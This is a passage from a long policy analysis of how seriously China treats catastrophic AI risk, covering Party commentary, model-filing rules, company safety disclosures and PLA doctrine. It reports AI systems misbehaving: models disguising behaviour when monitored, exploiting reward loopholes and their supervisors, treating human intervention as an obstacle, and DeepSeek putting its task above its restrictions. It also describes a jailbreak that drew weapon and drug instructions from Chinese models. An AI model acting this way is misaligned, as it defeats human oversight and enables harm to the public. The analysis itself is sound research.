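*Qiushi* carries unusual weight, so Western readers notice when it discusses AI risk. But the name can refer to the journal, its website or a sister magazine, *Red Flag Manuscripts*. The commentaries on Xi's speech appeared on the website, which publishes far more than the journal and has less authority. Yang's article came from *Red Flag Manuscripts*.

The journal's articles on AI vary a good deal. In May 2026 it published *Accurately Grasping the AI Frontier and the Competitive Landscape* (Yu 2026), by Yu Xiaohui, president and deputy Party secretary of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Yu opened with Xi's instructions on AI and with competition, describing faster development as a strategic question for China. His rank makes this good evidence of how officials were expected to talk about AI.

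On 15 July, two days before Xi's speech, the journal published *Let Technology Always Remain a Human Tool* (Wen Ping, 2026). Wen Ping is a pen name. Party publications often use one when an article represents an institution's view, so such an article can carry more authority than one signed by a professor. The title is close to what Xi said about human control, and the timing suggests that editors were preparing readers for his theme. Even so, the article opens with the promise of AI and describes it as a strategic technology leading a new industrial transformation.

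In mid-November, *Qiushi* published an article on an "intelligence explosion", the runaway growth in capability that some expect from recursive self-improvement. Matt Sheehan reportedly called it the strongest language of its kind in such an authoritative outlet. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Sheehan found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition.

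How much the article should change anyone's mind depends on whose name is on it. An institutional pen name like Wen Ping would suggest that part of the Party leadership wants officials to take the idea seriously. A minister's name would suggest that the article reflects a ministry's view. A scholar's name would show only that the editors were willing to print the idea, and there was already evidence of that. In January, *People's Daily* had published a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Yi Zeng, the scientist who warns of human extinction, under the title *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026).

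Other Party writers were less worried. Yang argued in June that AI is a tool that extends human abilities and has no independent will. He described panic about machines replacing people as a confusion that could lead to strategic mistakes. Anyone who cites *Qiushi*'s article as the Party's view has to account for Yang's, which a sister magazine published a few months earlier.

### The replies to American calls for a slowdown

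On the Monday the regulator published its new framework, a Foreign Ministry spokesman rejected the American warnings. He accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", the Los Angeles Times reports, and the ministry added that the American approach would disrupt global AI governance. State newspapers then attacked Amodei's motives.

Analysts who see China as a rival read this as hypocrisy, because Chinese officials write about losing control of AI and then dismiss the fear as soon as somebody proposes to act on it. Analysts who see China as a partner think the spokesman was rejecting an American proposal, which is different from denying the risk.

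The details of the proposal favour the partner reading. According to Mint, Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep its limits on chip exports and take other steps to slow China. A Chinese government that was terrified of AI would very probably have rejected the proposal too, so the reply is weak evidence either way. An American offer that put equal burdens on both countries would be a much better test.

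State media did the same in November, after the *New York Times* published an opinion piece predicting that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* called this a work of fiction and said Chinese public debate was more clear-eyed. It also endorsed stronger "risk awareness" and AI that is "secure and controllable". A newspaper written for foreigners has a strong incentive to deny that China is afraid, so its denial is about as uninformative as the spokesman's.

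### Which warnings spread

Chan's observation that loss of control keeps appearing in official documents is potentially the best evidence in these texts, but the order of publication matters. The regulator's 2025 warning and the May 2026 policy on AI agents both came before Xi's July speech, so their wording was not copied from it. Officials who used similar words after the speech may have been copying it, unless they added something of their own.

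Fan Yaolin's *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?* (2026), published in November in *Guangming Daily*, a national Party newspaper, argues that society needs AGI, but not one that is general in its abilities and out of control in its governance. Fan works at a research centre of the industry ministry, which has good reason to favour rapid adoption.

Fan warned that a model may disguise its behaviour when it has information about its training or monitoring, and that a habit of exploiting loopholes in its rewards may grow into exploiting the people who supervise it. He therefore doubted that developers could build first and add guardrails later. He thought safety had to be part of the structure, like the load-bearing parts of a building. His view is close to that of Western safety researchers and goes well beyond Xi's wording.

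Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, discussed similar issues at a conference on 20 November. Guangming Online's *How to Draw Boundaries for AI Agents* (2026) reports that he saw no evidence of consciousness in AI but thought an agent could be dangerous without it. If an agent gives its goal more weight than its constraints, it may treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it. This undercuts Yang's reassurance that AI is only a tool with no will of its own.

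Fang proposed four limits on AI. It could plan but not rewrite its final goals, and improve itself but not approve its own evolution. It could use resources but not set up a self-sustaining cycle of expansion, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. The second limit allows a form of self-improvement, as long as people approve each change.

Neither Fang nor Fan asked developers to slow down. Fan thought people who race for higher benchmark scores and people who call for a pause make the same mistake, because both argue about how capable AI should be before asking whether anyone can govern it. In July, Zhong came closest to Amodei by asking the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently, but also insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer to the risk.

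## What China does at home about catastrophic risk

Fang Binxing's four limits are only a proposal. The rules that Chinese companies must follow are better evidence of what Beijing worries about, because failed tests and late releases cost those companies money. Western analysts agree that China regulates its AI companies, but they disagree about which dangers the rules are meant to address.

### How a company files a model

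Since August 2023, China's rules on generative AI have required a company to file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The company tests its model against the regulator's standard and submits the results, and officials can question the model themselves before accepting the filing. A company that uses a model only for its own research does not have to file it.

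The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined the current standard in 2025. Companies must filter their training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. The questions must cover every language and type of content the service offers. The standard lists 31 main risks, some of which also appear in international standards. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list.

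One of the bodies that drafted the standard helped write a set of sample questions, which is sold as a supplement. The questions test whether a model answers that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that a public artwork can be a form of extremism.

In July 2025 the China Media Project tested three chatbots approved for use in China: GLM-4.5 from Z.ai (then usually called Zhipu), Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. It asked them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. GLM-4.5 and R1 named none and replied that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 named some but also praised the government's efforts. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, GLM-4.5 replied that there was no such thing.

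The answers show that the political part of the standard works, but the test was small, with only a few questions to three models, and it doesn't show what else the companies had tested for. At least one of DeepSeek's answers came through an outside provider, so the restriction was probably in the model itself and not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that these controls spread abroad as other countries adopt Chinese models.

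### Political tests or safety machinery

A rival reading is that the filing system is censorship under the name of safety. In December 2025 Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported a second experiment by the China Media Project. The testers used a simple jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and DeepSeek and Alibaba models gave them instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. OpenAI had blocked the same trick long before. The testers needed about five minutes, while Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that some models took up to seven hours to jailbreak.

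This is strong evidence that approval does not guarantee much protection against dangerous misuse. It is weaker evidence that the models guard political topics better than dangerous ones, because the testers asked the Uyghur question directly but used a jailbreak when asking about weapons. The same jailbreak might have got past the political controls too.

The partner reading is that China has built a regulatory system it could later use to address catastrophic risks. Officials can already block a model's public release, and companies are used to preparing for tests. Adding questions about biological weapons to those tests would not require a new agency. AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by Concordia AI, similarly notes that official guidelines for responding to AI emergencies barely mention frontier risks but set up procedures that a government would need in a catastrophe.

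A Chinese state body already tests AI models for one dangerous ability, helping with cyberattacks. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, published safety ratings for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, some of the country's best-known developers. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, AI Safety in China reports. But the models were already public. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of evaluations, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI (2026). This looks more like a certification scheme than a test that models must pass before release.

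Converting the filing system would also be harder than adding questions to a list. An official can judge a political answer by reading it, but to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers need biologists and must try to get around the model's safeguards. Testing for loss of control means giving a model tools and time and watching whether it deceives the people supervising it. Filing also comes too late for some dangers. A check before public release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test environment.

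CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, also ranked the risks in its 58-page report, based on how severe a harm would be, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. It rated loss of control a "medium-low priority", considering it very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Like the China Media Project, CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with Chinese laws, policies and values.

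CAICT believed the risk was real but thought dealing with it could wait. Its ranking is hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing privately regards runaway AI as an emergency, at least as of late 2025, and it doesn't fit the claim that Chinese institutions treat the danger as a foreign fantasy. CAICT's method ranks a danger lower until the technology is mature, and by then there may be little time to prepare. The report came out eight months before the Hugging Face attack, so CAICT might rank the risk higher today.

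### What companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed a set of AI safety commitments that included testing their models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in them "a surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards. The China Media Project objected that ten of the 17 had also helped write the filing standard, and so probably understood "safety" as the Party does. The companies could easily have meant both kinds of safety, since a firm that has to satisfy the regulator about what its models say about Taiwan may also worry about what its AI agents do.

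The companies' later actions are more informative. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments in July 2025. None of the Chinese companies that signed a separate international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The main exception was the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which worked with Concordia to publish a plan for managing frontier risks, along with test results.

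Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

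The 3.6 percent figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and versions of a model separately and did not apply one model's result to its whole family. It also included releases from 2021, when hardly anyone tested for catastrophic abilities, and gave no comparable figure for American companies. The finding about frontier models is more damaging because it concerns the systems most likely to be dangerous.

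Companies may also test without publishing. The news site Arab48 reports that DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations, has testers attack its models and maintains internal systems for managing risk. DeepSeek has published some results, including the jailbreak figures that Lingua Sinica used against it, but outsiders can't check the rest. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal tests. Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public. Z.ai opened a public ledger of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down and said future findings would go through state databases.

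Outside testing has begun to fill some of the gap. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, assessed version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model and found large improvements, with some results close to those of leading closed models. It also found cases in which the model prioritized finishing its task over following its restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Neither Fangcun, which sells safety services, nor Global Times, a Party newspaper, had an obvious reason to invent these cases.

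### Papers, money and adoption targets

Concordia's count of research papers is the most quoted measure of Chinese safety work. Concordia is well informed but not detached, since it advises companies on safety and works with some of the institutions it writes about.

Concordia AI counts technical papers on frontier safety by Chinese research groups. An earlier edition of its annual report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 a month, including work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on whether models seek power. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports about 36 a month by June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, a rise of almost 60 percent in ten months.

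More Chinese scientists are clearly working on the problem, or at least publishing on it. But comparing two months can mislead, since conference deadlines affect when papers appear. The count also treats minor and major papers alike, and a university paper may never influence a company's decisions. Progress on the safety of the models themselves has been uneven. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a May 2026 headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety stagnates".

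Funding is harder to compare because China has much less charitable giving overall than the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and expects well over $1 billion by next year. Independent AI safety work in China gets almost nothing by comparison, though Forbes counts 539 billionaires there. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, and much of it went to health and education. Chinese law also places charity under the Party's leadership.

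Some of the gap therefore comes from the small size of Chinese charity. On a rough calculation that treats all Western money for AI safety as American, Chinese donors would still give only about $9 million to $23 million a year if they gave the cause the same share of their total as American donors do. The estimates also cover only charity, so they leave out what Chinese state laboratories spend on safety and what American companies spend on their own safety teams. They are good evidence that China has few independent researchers, but they do not measure the country's total effort.

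Beijing has much more precise goals for using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. There is no equally prominent target for testing AI for dangerous abilities, so local officials who want promotion can expect their superiors to measure them on adoption rather than testing.

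These targets don't show that China is indifferent to catastrophe, because a government can put AI into factories and hospitals without trying to build superintelligence, and might think ordinary applications safer. But the plan includes agents, which act with little supervision, and China's internet regulator has warned about losing control of them. China is accepting more of a risk it has identified in return for growth.

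Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that this balance has shifted before, with China's leaders favouring growth when they feel technologically weak and reasserting control when they feel strong. That control has mostly been ideological. If the pattern holds, Chinese rules will probably tighten as Chinese models improve, and outside observers could easily mistake a campaign against political content for a response to catastrophic risk.

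### Has China ever held back a model?

The Chinese state is not publicly known to have delayed or blocked a model because it might cause a catastrophe, though it may have done so secretly. Its legal power to do so is also unclear. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called for a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of extremely risky AI. His proposal suggests he doesn't think existing law clearly gives the council this authority. He concedes that legal scholars disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law now.

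The closest case came from a company, Z.ai, which announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also set up a programme for selected security partners. Paying customers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) records that the weights were public on 28 August.

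Z.ai's developers saw that a dangerous ability had grown faster than they expected, said so, and waited before releasing the weights. The delay was a real, if small, sacrifice. The announcement was also good publicity, since it showed customers how powerful the model was. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights once they were out. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged the released model's safeguards weak, but they were writing for Anthropic, a competitor.

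By November other companies were making larger sacrifices than a two-week delay. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some cyber abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, giving up the open release that had made Qwen popular.

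The companies did this after the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on AI in October. The draft covers tools that could attack critical infrastructure, along with the weights and source code of very large or highly ranked models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who said the controls would prevent misuse and help keep AI under human control.

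The history of the policy points to other motives, such as protecting a valuable asset. When the ministry discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that summer, officials also talked about punishing the theft of AI technology and restricting who could invest in start-ups, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The draft also covers solar panels and gene therapy. And export controls don't stop a Chinese company from running a dangerous model at home, where it could also escape.

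Still, the draft names specific catastrophic misuses, and companies changed their products in response. It is the best evidence so far that Chinese concern about AI cyberattacks affects what developers release, but it says very little about loss of control.

A late model isn't always evidence of caution. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release, and Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attributes the delays to American limits on computing power and to better defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

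### The same yardstick for America

The American government has publicly restricted access to advanced AI models over safety concerns, and the Chinese government has not. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access, after researchers at Amazon showed that a jailbreak could make the model find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The suspension lasted 19 days and affected every customer in the world, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). The White House then told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this a de facto licensing regime without defined standards for what makes a model safe. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

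The Trump administration halted Fable 5, a leading American model, under export-control powers because it feared hacking and foreigners getting the model. The suspension became worldwide only because Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship. Halting a leading domestic model is a large sacrifice, and if China had done the same to DeepSeek, Western advocates of cooperation would cite it constantly as a sign of concern about AI risk. But Trump dismisses warnings about AI. Chinese analysts cannot infer from the suspension that he fears losing control of it, and American analysts should be equally careful about what they infer from China's export controls.

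American companies get better safety grades than Chinese ones, but their grades are still poor. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, and its panel included Yi Zeng. The last column, existential safety, covers matters such as a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control.

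| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | F |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |
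| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a Chinese firm that tests in private may get a lower grade than it deserves. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

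The Chinese companies' models are less capable and so arguably need fewer precautions, but this explains only part of the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for catastrophic risk in 2023, when their models were far weaker than the best Chinese models of 2026. None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published one. The panel thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and described leaving the problem entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

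The American and Chinese governments both do less than they would if they put catastrophic risk first. This weakens a common argument for the rival reading, that China's expressions of concern must be fake because it does so little. Competition can lead people who fear catastrophe to run a company or government much as they would if they didn't. Several American companies that retreated from their promises are run by people who have warned about AI for years.

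China's reliability as a partner depends on what it will do under pressure, and at home Beijing has mostly chosen growth and political control. But American negotiators would have trouble asking Beijing for compulsory tests of dangerous abilities, because Trump's executive order of June 2026 makes it voluntary for developers to give the government early access to their models.

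## What Chinese military doctrine shows

The PLA has its own ambitious plans for AI. Those who doubt that China takes catastrophic AI risk seriously argue that a state would not race to hand military decisions to machines if it feared losing control of them. But many of the officers and engineers who write for Chinese military journals distrust the technology they want to build, which complicates this argument.

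### What intelligentized warfare means

The PLA divides its modernization into three overlapping stages called mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Informatization means using computer networks for command, intelligence and precision strikes, and intelligentization adds AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study, notes that Xi told the PLA at the 2017 Party Congress to speed up intelligentization. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general who had served at the Central Military Commission, the PLA's top command, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, traced part of the PLA's interest in AI to AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016.

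China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", but admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Since then, intelligent warfare has become part of the PLA's official goals. The Pentagon's latest annual study of the Chinese military, *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic* (2025), quotes a goal for 2027 of accelerating all three stages together.

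The PLA has never published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, according to Bresnick, and it keeps the definition vague on purpose. Western analysts therefore piece the doctrine together from articles, exercises and contracts. The Pentagon describes a "core operational concept" called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, in which the PLA would connect its sensors and forces under a centralized command. It would use AI to sort the information, find weak points in the American military and help commanders decide quickly.

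Chinese theorists value speed because they hope to defeat enemy commanders as well as enemy weapons. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, describes a "cognitive confrontation" in which PLA leaders overwhelm their opponents psychologically by making better and faster decisions.

Autonomy is partly a response to unreliable communications. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and radio hardly works underwater. Some of the writers Bresnick read want to improve the links, while others want machines that can operate without them.

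### The case that the army is not afraid

Kania found Chinese military thinkers who expected a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to keep up. An army that expects this has a strong reason to take people out of decisions, because a commander who checks every recommendation could lose to one who doesn't. In 2021 America's National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because it thought China and Russia probably wouldn't keep their commitments.

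The PLA is also buying and testing AI. CSET researchers studied 2,857 AI-related defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024. One of the researchers, Cole McFaul, was surprised by "the sheer ambition" of the effort. In 2026 exercises, Chinese forces used AI to recognise targets and distribute fire, along with systems that advise commanders, according to a summary by SANA, the Syrian state news agency, of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*.

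The Pentagon adds that China's revised strategy shows a growing "comfort with military escalation", including against the United States. If Chinese generals think they can escalate a war and still control it, they may also be overconfident about machines that speed it up.

But the same Pentagon report describes an army preoccupied with control. PLA writings on "war control" call for managing the timing, pace, scope and scale of a conflict, and commanders are supposed to moderate escalation if war cannot be avoided. A machine that escalated by itself would defeat this aim. Multi-Domain Precision Warfare also sends information up to a central command, so it could leave senior officers with more decisions to make, which would fit the Party's wish to command the army. Bresnick worries in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralized decision-making may stop the PLA from making good use of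 AI advice.

Contracts and exercises don't show where the PLA draws the line between software that advises and software that decides. Software can carry out most of the steps in an attack by recognising a target and assigning a weapon to it. An officer may still have to approve the shot, but his approval may not be much of a check if he has only four seconds to give it.

### What Chinese military writers worry about

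CSET has twice studied Chinese journal articles on military AI. It chose journals because high-level plans are a poor guide to what developers do, and because critics could dismiss Beijing's public statements as empty. The first study, by Ryan Fedasiuk, covered 58 articles written from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These writers expected AI to improve detection, but they were still struggling with the gap between existing systems and full autonomy.

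Bresnick read 130 articles published from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, researchers in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. The authors wrote in Chinese for other specialists, so they had little reason to feign concern to influence Washington.

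Many of them did not trust the systems. They complained that nobody could explain how machine-learning models reached their conclusions, and that enemies could fool the models with doctored inputs or corrupt their training data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training the models. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data still existed only on paper. Others pointed out that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face.

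Beyond weapons that don't work, authors warned that commanders might rely too much on AI and escalate a conflict by accident, that opaque algorithms would be risky in nuclear command or early warning, and that losing control of AI systems could make a war spread. One warned that people might never be able to control AI completely, which could endanger society. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* quotes Bresnick as saying that many of these experts fear "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, even to nuclear war. A nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system would count as a catastrophic AI risk, even though it wouldn't require superintelligence.

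Bresnick's sample probably exaggerates how common these fears are. He searched for articles that mentioned AI together with weapons, nuclear weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, so he was bound to find many authors who think about escalation. He then focused on articles about obstacles. He also doesn't claim that the authors influence the PLA, and some of them may know little about its secret work. Censorship could bias the sample in the other direction by removing the harshest criticism.

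The authors also generally wanted to go ahead with military AI. They called AI a "double-edged sword", but most of their remedies were better data, better sensors, technical standards and more testing. At least one explicitly urged caution in using it. An engineer who says a weapon is unreliable may be asking for money to fix it, and fixing it would make the PLA more willing to use it.

The doubts do not seem to have slowed the programme. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), writing for RAND, an American research organisation, describe intelligentization as increasingly central to the PLA and a top priority for Xi. They reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related publications, along with statements by senior officers.

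### Two promises about human control

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official Chinese summary echoed the White House statement, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, so Beijing publicly accepted the commitment. Even a short statement was unusual, because China had long resisted American attempts to discuss nuclear arms.

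Agreeing to the statement required little sacrifice and so signaled little, because hardly any leader would want a machine to launch his nuclear weapons. For the same reason, China's promise was probably sincere, and its own experts had already warned against using opaque AI in nuclear command. The statement did not cover systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response, though a false warning could still lead the person making the final decision to start a war. It also gave neither country a way to check on the other.

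The Department of War says the PLA rejected a meeting with the American defense secretary in November 2024, which did not suggest that preventing accidental war had become urgent for China. Officials from the two militaries had, however, discussed crisis communications in October.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 sounds broader, but the evidence for it is weaker and comes mainly from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, report him giving more than one version of the promise. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He later said no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

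These versions would allow very different weapons. If an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the swarm would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human was involved in launching the operation. But it would violate the first version, which covers any military decision.

China's record of the meeting does not mention a military promise. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is close to what he said in July, and it could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. Xinhua was willing to report agreements from the meeting, since it recorded one to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

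Xi may have accepted the military promise in private and left it out of the public account, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into something more specific. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent was at Trump's side when the meeting began. He was therefore well placed to know what was said, but he was also presenting the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements. Trump spoke more vaguely of "joint guardrails".

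TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which actions count as major and how much a person has to do to be "involved". Until Beijing publishes the promise, Xi could ignore it with almost no consequences. The understanding is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese concern than the 2024 statement, even though it would cover far more if both governments put it in writing.

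### Autonomous weapons at the UN and REAIM

China told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in April 2018 that it favoured a ban on using, but not developing, fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kania noted at the time that the Chinese air force announced a competition for autonomous drone swarms the same day.

China also defined the banned weapons very narrowly. Under its position paper, a weapon would be banned only if it was lethal, operated without human control throughout its mission, couldn't be stopped once started and killed indiscriminately. It also had to learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expected. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so China was offering to give up almost nothing. The ban would allow a drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch.

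The last part of the definition describes a machine that expands its own abilities beyond human expectations, which is close to what researchers fear from frontier AI. Chinese diplomats were describing such a machine years before ChatGPT, which suggests that somebody in the Chinese government had thought about loss of control by 2018. It doesn't show that the PLA changed any weapon as a result.

China has a mixed record at REAIM, a series of international summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. In The Hague in 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 countries signed the final declaration, but neither China nor the United States did.

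None of these documents was binding, so China's refusal in Seoul is stronger evidence of its position than its support in The Hague. The refusal is some evidence that China gave military restraint a low priority or wanted to keep its options open, but China may also have objected to a process led by American allies. The United States also refused in A Coruña, so Americans who hold China's refusal against it have to explain their own government's.

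### The same test for the American military

A government can pursue military AI and still worry about the risks of advanced AI, as the United States did in 2023. In August, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. Two months later, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to share safety test results for their most powerful models with the government. A Chinese analyst who looked only at Replicator would have wrongly concluded that Washington wasn't worried about advanced AI. The two policies were compatible because Replicator was about winning a war in the Pacific, while the order was largely about what frontier models might do.

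The Trump administration has gone further with military AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) says that in December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, which gives its staff commercial AI models, beginning with Google's, and announced that it would add xAI's Grok models. On 30 September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in war, but Congress has not passed them.

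American rules also allow weapons considerable autonomy. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Bresnick found that Chinese experts' concerns about untrustworthy AI largely matched the Pentagon's. Both militaries are adopting the technology despite distrusting it, as one would expect if each feared that the other would adopt it first.

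Doctrine is therefore much better evidence of how the PLA wants to fight than of whether China's leaders fear runaway AI. A general may worry that a drone will attack the wrong ship without having thought about a model copying itself out of a laboratory, while another may be willing to let missile defences fire automatically and still be terrified of superintelligence.

Military control of AI and the risks that worry AI researchers are becoming harder to separate as frontier models enter military work. The Pentagon thinks language models could help the PLA write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor propaganda. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI and Anthropic models for this training. The PLA has also begun to discuss AGI. In January 2025 its official newspaper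 published an article on AGI and warfare in a regular column on intelligentized warfare, according to *PLA Daily translation*, an English version posted on the forum LessWrong. If the PLA puts a frontier model into its command systems, an escape or a deception by that model would also be a military failure, so what Chinese officers write about control would become more relevant to the risks that worry AI researchers.

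## China's record at AI safety summits and in institute networks

At the REAIM summits on military AI, China endorsed a general call for responsible use but not the more detailed blueprint. Its record at the larger summits on civilian AI is similar. Its absences from civilian bodies are harder to interpret because Western governments and their allies set up most of them.

### Four summits

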